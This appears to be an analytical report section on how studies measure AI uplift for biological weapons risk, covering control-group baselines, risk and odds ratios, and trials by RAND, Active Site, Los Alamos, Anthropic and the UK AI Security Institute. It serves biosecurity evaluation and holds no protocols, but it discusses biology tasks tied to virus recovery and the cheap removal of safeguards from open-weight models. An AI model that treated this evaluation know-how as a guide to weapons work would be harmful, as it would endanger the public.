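The closing section of the full RAND report states that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". But the report's opening summary suggests that language models do not substantially increase the risks of attack planning. RAND's published abstract makes a stronger claim, that existing models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack", although the study measured the quality of written plans, not the risk of an attack. Walsh quotes a still broader claim, which he attributes to the final report and its press release, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor.

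Other researchers repeated the finding. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open research problems, cited both studies as suggesting that current models were no more helpful than internet search. It also warned, citing Marcus, that the samples were small and the results inconclusive. Peppin and colleagues listed RAND's sample size as 45, the number of people in all 15 teams. A reader could easily take that for 45 independent results, but the main comparison had 12.

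The strongest statement came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, which examined the risks of open-weight models in 2024. Its chapter *Public Safety* considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and stated that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" relative to open sources on the internet.

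NTIA named its baseline, which many such statements fail to do, but it expressed no uncertainty. The footnote to the sentence cites no uplift study, only a possible counterexample, Google's protein-structure program AlphaFold. Slightly earlier in the same chapter, NTIA had written that it "remains unclear" how the weapons information from open models compares with what people can get from search engines and other sources. There it cited RAND's study, the only uplift trial mentioned in its discussion of these weapons. It also acknowledged that previous evaluations might not cover all available open models.

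RAND's study could not have supported such a broad statement. It covered only biological attacks, not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, and tested only two models. Most importantly, it did not test models without safeguards, which were central to NTIA's inquiry. NTIA pointed out that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If LLM A's users went back to Google because the model kept refusing to answer, their scores are a poor guide to what they could do with a model that never refuses.

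NTIA said that future models might pose a risk, particularly if they became much better at multi-step reasoning. A 2024 statement about "current models" could soon go out of date even if it was true at the time. RAND later published Brent and McKelvey's paper, which argues that models from 2024 do increase the risk but has no control group. More direct evidence came in 2026, when *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reported that novices with models were about four times as accurate as an internet-only control group.

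## What the internet-only group may use in laboratory trials

Researchers who run laboratory trials, like those who run planning studies, have to decide what counts as the internet, how long people may use it and what equipment they have. These decisions probably matter more in laboratory trials, because people learn practical work from videos, colleagues and their own failures as well as from text.

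The largest public trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a control group of 76 and an AI group of 77. Participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so many knew some of the theory.

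Participants attempted five tasks. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring a quantity of RNA. Together, the five tasks imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

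### What the control group had and lacked

Control participants could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, online courses, open textbooks, scientific databases and preprints. They could read discussion forums, question-and-answer sites and social media, but could not post, comment or vote. The researchers blocked email, messaging apps and chatrooms so that participants could not ask other people for help. They also blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied for the study and were not allowed to research the tasks outside sessions.

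The AI group had the same internet access under the same rules, plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop dangerous exchanges.

Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and were given an objective for each task without a written method. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Before random assignment, everyone also had four hours of training in using language models.

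Most of the control group seem to have followed the rules. In a survey at the end, 65 said they had never used AI during the study, four said they had used it once or occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

### What the trial found

| Task | Control group | AI group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
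| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.5 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.6 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the control group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.76). No difference on any individual task was statistically significant either, though cell culture came close (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable because people who keep attending with a model may differ from those who keep attending without one.

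Other results suggested that the models helped. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, on average, than the internet-only group. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into a total of 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. For the core sequence, the model gives a ratio of 1.3 even though the observed ratio was 0.79, because it also uses results from tasks on which the AI group did better. This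 is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree on every task, but the cloning result gives some reason to doubt that.

### When almost everyone in the control group fails

When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The control group's actual success rate was about a third of what they had assumed. Only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, when the researchers had expected 58.5% and 42%. Cell culture went about as expected, with 55% succeeding against an assumed 53%. Because participants had to pass all three tasks, the shortfalls in cloning and virus production compounded.

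With so few successes, the ratio depends on a few people. If one more person had succeeded in the AI group and one fewer in the control group, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13, a risk ratio of about 2.6, to pass the trial's significance test.

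Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would detect an effect only 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17%, and the trial would detect the effect 73% of the time.

However, the low rate weakens the test of the ratio much more than the test of the difference. If AI had added the 21.6 percentage points that the researchers expected, the trial would almost certainly have detected it, even from the lower starting point. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The result is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not enable a large share of novices to complete this work in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether they doubled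 the small number who could.

Specialists had also misjudged the baseline. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, to predict the results beforehand. The median forecast was 12% for the control group and 27% for the AI group. The virologists' medians were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Their ratio of 1.3 was still lower than the superforecasters' ratio of about 2 (8% and 16%), because the virologists expected novices to do well even without AI.

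METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had a researcher on the trial. It counts the measured control rate among the study's main contributions because people had disagreed widely about what novices could do (METR 2026). A later trial can use that rate for planning, but not in place of its own control group unless the participants, tasks and rules are much the same.

### How the rules could affect measured uplift

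Critics of the trial have objected that a real attacker could post questions on forums as well as read them, or write to a scientist under a pretext. Blocking human help probably increased the measured uplift, because beginners in the AI group could ask the chatbot questions, and the control group had no substitute. But it could also have reduced the uplift, because participants could not show a model's advice to an experienced biologist, who might have noticed that it was wrong.

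One proposal is to allow both groups every realistic tool, including contact with people, and vary only access to the AI. That would represent an attacker's situation better but make the trial harder to control, because the quality of help would depend on who replied, and some replies would probably come from people using chatbots.

The direction of a bias affects how to read a null result. If blocking human help inflated uplift, finding no large uplift is more convincing, because the model made little difference even with that advantage. If a rule reduced uplift, the same finding is less reassuring.

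Supplying the laboratory may have reduced it. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a workspace, and a model might help with both. For someone who has to do everything, the overall risk ratio is roughly the product of two others:

overall ratio = ratio for setting up × ratio for laboratory work

Suppose a model makes success in the laboratory 1.4 times as likely. If it also doubled the chance of getting a working laboratory, the overall ratio would be 2.8. If it made no difference to setting up, the ratio would stay at 1.4, but the difference in success rates would shrink because fewer people would reach the bench. A trial with a free laboratory can therefore understate the ratio while overstating the percentage-point gain. (The formula assumes that the people who reach the bench with a model's help are as capable as those who get there without it.)

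The time limit could have made AI's measured benefit either too large or too small. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and could not do homework. With more time, the control group might have caught up on cell culture, where part of the AI group's advantage was speed. On other tasks, more of the AI group than the control group had got partway by the end, and some of them might have finished with extra weeks. People might also have learned to use the models better. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an experiment that was going wrong might have produced better advice. METR says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

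Withholding written methods probably increased uplift, because a language model can find and interpret a method. People who already have a good method need less help from the model, and some tests give both groups a key scientific paper. Blocking AI search summaries also leaves more for the model to add, though whether an internet without AI is still a realistic baseline is a separate question.

### YouTube and tacit knowledge

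Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This suggests that the control group had a good source of help with practical work, though it does not prove that YouTube helped more than all the models together, because the AI group divided its praise among models from three companies. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is difficult to explain in text. If the trial had limited the control group to written sources, it might well have done worse at these tasks, and the models would have appeared more useful.

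In the control group, people who searched YouTube more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture, but the AI group showed almost no such relationship. This would make sense if the models partly replaced the videos. However, the pattern in the control group fell just short of statistical significance, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and keen participants may have both searched more and done better.

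During the trial, control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while AI users became less convinced that it had. Neither group could observe how it would have done in the other condition, so these opinions are a poor substitute for comparing the two groups' results.

How much tacit knowledge protects against misuse depends on which skills the term covers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could write down but often don't, "somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as muscle memory, and "communal" knowledge belongs to a team whose members know how to work together. They argue that people often treat these as one large obstacle, although someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning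 to diagnose a new kind of failure can take years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

The trial partly supports them. More than half of the control group managed cell culture without a teacher, which surprised Hong and colleagues because they associate the task with tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor. Progress was still slow, with a median time to success of about 45 days. The participants also had a working laboratory with safety staff, which a person learning alone would not have.

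The much lower success rates for cloning and virus production fit the opposing view. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next one is essential, and can't be learned from a textbook alone. A chatbot might help, because a user can describe the failure and ask about it. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the same article that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice who follows a wrong answer may not know whether the answer or their own technique caused the failure.

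### Wrong plans or unskilled hands?

That problem was especially serious in the cloning task, according to a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND. Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a language model. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI group members who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the others seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

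Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. They checked the participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven had used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, whereas the original coding implied a success rate of 12 in 56 (21%).

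In the conversation logs, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could show greater uplift.

The recoding changes the explanation for the AI group's low success rate and weakens the claim that manual skill was the main obstacle to cloning. It does not change the measured uplift, which still comes from 12 successes among 77 people with AI and 14 among 76 without. It also leaves the baseline unchanged, because it covers only the AI group. If control participants chose the wrong materials just as often, the models probably made little difference to the choice, but if they chose better, the models may have misled people. Hong and colleagues found that the groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but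 the recoding showed that their measure of correct requests was too lenient.

The 41% success rate may overstate how well everyone else would have done with a workable plan, because people who worked out a sound plan despite bad advice may also have been more capable in the laboratory. As an optimistic illustration, suppose better models had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded. That would be about 25 successes, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. The risk ratio for cloning would be about 1.75 instead of 0.85. But 17 of the 29 people who did have workable plans failed, so good advice would not have removed the practical difficulty.

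### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States handled human help differently. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees without laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups of five. One group could use only non-AI sources on the internet, and the other could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had about three days and two attempts to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. The researchers supplied the materials and equipment.

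On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's final total as three, but it describes one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. The risk ratio is 2 if the correct total is two and 1.3 if it is three.

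A specialist also offered brief help to participants in either group who got stuck, so that they could continue, which means the control group was not strictly internet-only. This help probably made the groups more alike, especially on the second attempt, and the researchers warn against treating the control group's success as a true baseline. Active Site's participants had nobody to ask, so the two studies' control rates would not be comparable even if the tasks had been the same.

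The Los Alamos researchers argue that the best tasks are ones that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a task that most people finish leaves little room for uplift. Whether this conflicts with the lesson of the Active Site trial depends on the size of the effect. A difficult task can clearly show a model raising the success rate from nearly 0% to 30%, but detecting a rise from 5% to 10% requires many more people than either study had.

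The researchers suggest making tasks difficult enough by limiting time, leaving out some materials or mislabelling samples. These obstacles would lower the control group's success rate, but they would also affect what the trial measures. A model that is good at spotting mislabelled samples would show high uplift, even if a real attacker would never face that problem. Splitting the work into stages, which they also recommend, seems safer. Participants who fail one stage can still attempt the next, so the researchers can measure the control group's success rate at each stage and see where the model helps.

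## Uplift ratios and the safeguard decisions built on them

In May 2025, shortly before the Active Site trial began, Anthropic had to decide how strongly to protect its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company had no large laboratory trial to draw on, so it relied on automated tests, the opinions of biodefence specialists, and trials in which people wrote plans. It summarised each planning trial as the ratio of the average score of people with Claude to the average score of people with only the internet.

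Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also requires them if it has not yet established that a model is far enough below that threshold. Its own trials covered only biology, and it relied on government partners for the other kinds of weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) justifies the internet-only baseline by calling the internet the "most easily accessible alternative" to a model.

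### Two rounds of planning trials

Anthropic ran two trials of its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one with its own employees and one with outsiders recruited by the company Sepal. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the AI group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric.

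Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with groups of 8 to 10 outsiders who had up to two days.

| Model | Participants | Internet only | With Claude | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sepal recruits | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Sepal and Mercor recruits | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
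| Claude Opus 4 | Sepal and Mercor recruits | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic used the same two thresholds in both rounds. A ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The company attributed these numbers to its own threat analysis, but Ho and Berg complain that readers can't tell where they came from.

Anthropic contrasts its results with RAND's null result from 2023 and points to how much models had improved by mid-2025. That improvement probably explains part of the difference, but RAND's teams also had to work around refusals, while Anthropic's participants did not.

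### What the scores measure

The percentages are average marks, so the 2.53 ratio in the Opus 4 trial compares marks rather than success rates. Every participant, with or without the model, made at least one critical error. If success means a plan without critical errors, both groups had success rates of zero, and their ratio can't be calculated. People with Opus 4 did make substantially fewer critical errors, which is evidence that the model brought them closer to a workable plan.

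The thresholds, however, came from an analysis of what would matter in a "real-world" trial. Anthropic applied them to written plans as a precaution, because a written test leaves out obstacles such as hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. This is cautious if those obstacles reduce a model's advantage. But giving marks for partial progress can make the ratio too small. Suppose an attack needs two independent steps, and people get each one right 25% of the time without a model and 63% of the time with it, a ratio of about 2.5. They would get both right about 6% of the time without the model and 40% with it, a ratio of more than 6. If the attack also needs a third step that nobody can do, even with the model, the model makes no difference to the outcome.

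The choice of measure matters too. Opus 4's scores give a ratio of about 2.5 and a difference of 38 percentage points. They also give an odds ratio, if one treats the scores as chances of success:

odds with Opus 4 = 0.63 / 0.37 ≈ 1.70

odds with the internet only = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33

odds ratio ≈ 1.70 / 0.33 ≈ 5.1

Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range when calculated the way Anthropic does it. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for that kind of ratio would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold for significant additional risk.

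### The ceiling on the ratio

If nobody can score more than 100%, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, the ratio can be at most 4, so Opus 4 could not have reached the threshold of 5 even if everyone using it had written a perfect plan. Ho and Berg point out that the AI group would have needed to score 125%. They allow that the scale might go above 100%, since Anthropic did not state its range.

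Anthropic also gave an alternative form of the upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. If it means the difference between the scores, the AI group would have needed 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that it may instead mean the difference divided by the AI group's score. Writing *a* for the AI group's score, *c* for the control group's and *R* for their ratio, this is:

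(*a* − *c*) / *a* = 1 − 1/*R*

This equals 0.8 exactly when *R* is 5, so under that definition the alternative is the same threshold. A control score of 25% makes the upper threshold unreachable under either reading.

The lower threshold, which matters more in a trial meant to rule out danger, could still be reached, since a score of 70% with the model would have given a ratio of 2.8. But if the control group had scored above about 36%, even a perfect score with the model would have given a ratio below 2.8, and every model would have appeared acceptable, however capable.

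When a control group does well, a study can measure only a small uplift ratio. If 80% of the control group succeeds, for example, the ratio can't exceed 1.25, even if everyone with AI succeeds. Anthropic ran into this limit in a small laboratory pilot in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. It concluded that the pilot provided no strong evidence about uplift either way, though it did suggest that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many people thought.

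An absolute threshold avoids the ceiling. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the AI group would indicate ASL-3 capabilities, while a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Opus 4's score of 63% falls between the two. Because this test doesn't depend on the control group, it can give a different result from the ratio. A model that raised scores from 60% to 85% would pass the 80% threshold with a ratio of only 1.4, while one that raised them from 5% to 25% would have a ratio of 5, although most of each plan would still be wrong.

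### How a different control group could change the verdict

The next table holds the AI group's score at 63%, the result for Opus 4, and varies only the control group's score. The 25% row is Anthropic's result, and the others are hypothetical.

| Control score | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio | Position on Anthropic's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.3 | 51 points | 12.5 | Significant additional risk |
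| 22% | 2.9 | 41 points | 6.0 | Between the thresholds |
| 25% | 2.5 | 38 points | 5.1 | Acceptable |
| 40% | 1.6 | 23 points | 2.6 | Acceptable |

A control score just below 22.5% would have put Opus 4's uplift ratio above 2.8. In a control group of ten, one person scoring a little over 25 percentage points lower could make that difference. Recruiting people who know less biology, shortening the trial or blocking a useful website could have the same effect. These changes would probably lower the AI group's score too, but not necessarily in proportion. A company that wanted a reassuringly low ratio could get one by recruiting people who are good at finding things online.

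The groups were also too small to tell reliably whether Opus 4's ratio was above or below 2.8. If the ±13% in each group is the spread of individual scores, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.75 to 3.6. If the ±13% is instead the uncertainty in each average, the interval would be wider.

### Why the control scores looked stable

Deloitte changed its rubric between the two rounds, so the similar control group scores across the three trials (24%, 27% and 25%) don't show that Anthropic had found a stable baseline. Under the updated rubric, the ratio for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 is therefore fairly compared with 1.53, which makes the improvement between the models look much larger than the original figures do.

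Anthropic kept its thresholds at 2.8 and 5 when the rubric changed. If the old rubric raised Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion as 3.7 Sonnet's, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5, well above the lower threshold. This is a rough guess, because a rubric can affect two models' scores differently. Still, a ratio threshold keeps its meaning only if the grading stays the same.

Differences between recruits had little effect on the uplift ratio within the first round. Anthropic's employees scored higher than the outsiders, by 3 points without a model and 7 points with one, but the ratio was about 2.1 in both trials. Control groups are harder to compare between rounds, because a stricter rubric and more capable recruits could have cancelled each other out, leaving the average near 25%. Grading the earlier control groups' plans with the new rubric, and publishing the scores, would show whether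 this happened.

### The decision to activate ASL-3

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, which, taken literally, gave no reason to apply ASL-3 protections. Anthropic judged the result close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for those protections, which was sensible given the size of the trial. The company kept Sonnet 4, whose ratio was 1.70, at the lower ASL-2.

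Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests. Some outside specialists who questioned Opus 4 also reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. But specialists from Deloitte found that it still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

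Anthropic had also largely decided on stronger protections before the trial. After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it chose to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to practice improving them. The trial result was therefore one reason among several, and a ratio of 2.0 might well have led to the same decision.

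The new protections included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful biological information, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. To reach that conclusion, it would have to decide how small the uplift must be and which baseline to measure it against. It said it measured success relative to "tools available in 2023", which could include early chatbots, whereas the trial's control group had only basic internet resources.

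Despite its weaknesses, this trial gave outsiders more to examine than most developers offered. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Meta had run such trials on earlier models, but Ho and Berg found that only Anthropic explicitly claimed to have run them on its current models.

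### The UK institute's odds ratio

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also uses an internet-only baseline but reports its result as an odds ratio. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. Those using advanced AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

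The interval is well above 1, so this is good evidence that the models helped people write protocols. It does not reveal how many people they helped, because the institute published the odds ratio without the two groups' success rates. The same odds ratio is compatible with very different results:

| Internet-only success (hypothetical) | Success with AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
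| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| 25% | 61% | 36 points | 2.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 |

The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when success is rare in both groups. It has no ceiling, which helps when the control group does well, but people easily mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. That wording would be about right if almost nobody in the control group succeeded, but would greatly exaggerate the effect if half of them did.

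The difference in measures also makes the UK result look much larger than Anthropic's. If a quarter of the institute's control group had written feasible protocols, its 4.7 would correspond to a risk ratio of 2.4, slightly below the 2.53 for Opus 4. This does not show that the models helped equally, because the two studies had different tasks and outcomes, but it does mean that 4.7 and 2.53 are not evidence that the UK institute found a bigger effect.

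Writing a feasible protocol is also easier than carrying it out. The institute says novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It did not publish a control group's success rate with this claim, and the more capable or determined novices may have used the model more. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement in completing the core laboratory work.

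*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports as its headline result that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than the internet-only group, but the interval it gives for that figure is for an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% in the internet-only group and over 17% in the group with models, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The difference between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies is modest here because accuracy was low in both groups.

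The gap between the ratio and the odds ratio is much wider for some of the paper's individual tests. On a coding task from a benchmark called ABC-Bench, average scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, a ratio of 4.7. Treating the scores as probabilities gives an odds ratio of about 17. On the Virology Capabilities Test, scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, a ratio of 5.4. This ratio is higher than the one for coding largely because the control group scored so low. In percentage points, the models helped far more with coding, raising scores by 61 points compared with 23 for virology.

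## Human experts as the baseline

Most of the control groups described so far could search the internet but had nobody to ask. Before chatbots, someone stuck on a difficult piece of laboratory work would usually have looked for a person who had done it before, so researchers often compare AI with human experts as well as with search engines. The phrase "expert baseline" can refer to three different comparisons:

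- a novice with AI against an expert's own score
- a novice with AI against a novice whom an expert is helping
- an expert with AI against the same expert without it

The easiest comparison is between the scores of a novice with AI and an expert without it, because researchers only have to give both the same questions. But the two people differ in much more than their access to AI, so measuring uplift still requires a group of novices without AI. The other two comparisons measure uplift, one for people who could otherwise turn to an expert and the other for people who are already experts.

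### Adding a resource and replacing one

In the invented example used earlier, 20% of people succeed with internet search, 30% with a model and 40% with a hired expert. Suppose that everyone has internet search, and that 45% succeed with both an expert and a model. The value of the model then depends on the comparison:

added to internet search: 30 − 20 = +10 points

added to an expert's help: 45 − 40 = +5 points

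substituted for an expert: 30 − 40 = −10 points

A group that already employs a biologist will keep the biologist when it gets a chatbot, so the model adds 5 points. The 10-point loss matters to someone choosing between the biologist and the chatbot, perhaps because hiring is expensive or risky. For someone who could never have recruited an expert, the baseline is still the internet.

A model may add less for a novice who has an expert's help than for one who has a search engine, because the expert already answers many of the same questions. It may add more if the expert notices the model's mistakes before the novice acts on them. Finding out whether the expert or the model gives better answers is not enough to determine how well they work together.

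### How the Virology Capabilities Test set its expert score

Claims that AI has overtaken virologists often rely on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation built the test. Virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience wrote more than 500 questions about practical problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and 322 remained.

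For the human score, virologists answered questions matched to the specialities they claimed. They had not written or reviewed these questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the results. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average.

That seems low for people working in their own fields, but the scoring is strict. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one independently with 78% accuracy would get the whole question right only about 22% of the time (0.78⁶).

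The correct answers represent the consensus of a few virologists, so the score measures how often one virologist agrees with a small panel. SecureBio found that individual virologists agreed with the panel less often than it had expected. It also noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the official answer, so some of the answers marked wrong may reflect real scientific disagreement.

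The experts were also not allowed to consult colleagues. The virologist who wrote the SecureBio post recalls that researchers with a failed experiment would consult several colleagues, each with long experience of a particular technique. The VCT tests how well a model could replace those conversations, but the human score is that of a specialist working alone with half an hour. A laboratory team would probably do better.

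SecureBio also removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This makes sense for a test of expertise, but it lowers the score of any internet-only control group that later takes the test. The gap between AI users and internet users on the VCT therefore probably overstates how much a model helps with a typical virology problem. The gap is a better measure of how much a model helps with problems that a beginner would otherwise need an expert to solve.

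OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test. The experts' 22.1% is not directly comparable, because each expert answered only questions in their own field. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. The expert score also depends on which questions are included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses only the questions without images, gives an expert score of 21.1%.

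By early 2025, models had passed experts on some tests but not others. AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, where experts averaged 79%. On the harder BioLP-bench, another OpenAI model scored 34% and experts 38%. Anthropic later reported that Claude had gone from below the expert score on the VCT to comfortably above it within a year.

AI Frontiers also argues that some companies set their safety thresholds too far above expert level, so that a real virologist would count as "not concerning enough" despite having the skills to cause serious harm. This is a good objection to waiting until a model far outscores experts. However, virologists could cause harm partly because of their practical skill and access to laboratories, which a model with the same test score doesn't provide.

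### Novices with AI against experts

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, compares novices with and without AI to experts. It tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten novices, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, took the VCT and five other written tests, alternating between using only the internet and using AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They did the longer computer-based tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

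On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, including these two. The experts still scored higher on the fourth, a test of molecular biology.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts with the internet | Difference |
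|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | +5.5 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | +10.3 points |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | −7.2 points |

The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying the odds for the internet-only accuracy of about 5% by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18% with AI, close to the paper's figure of "over 17%".

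The study provides good evidence that AI helped novices on these tests, but the comparison with experts is less certain. Novices had up to an hour and a half for each VCT question, three to six times as long as the experts. Novices without AI barely improved their scores as they kept working, but those with AI improved over time on most tests, so a shorter limit might have reduced their lead. However, the experts had an advantage too, because they answered questions in their own fields.

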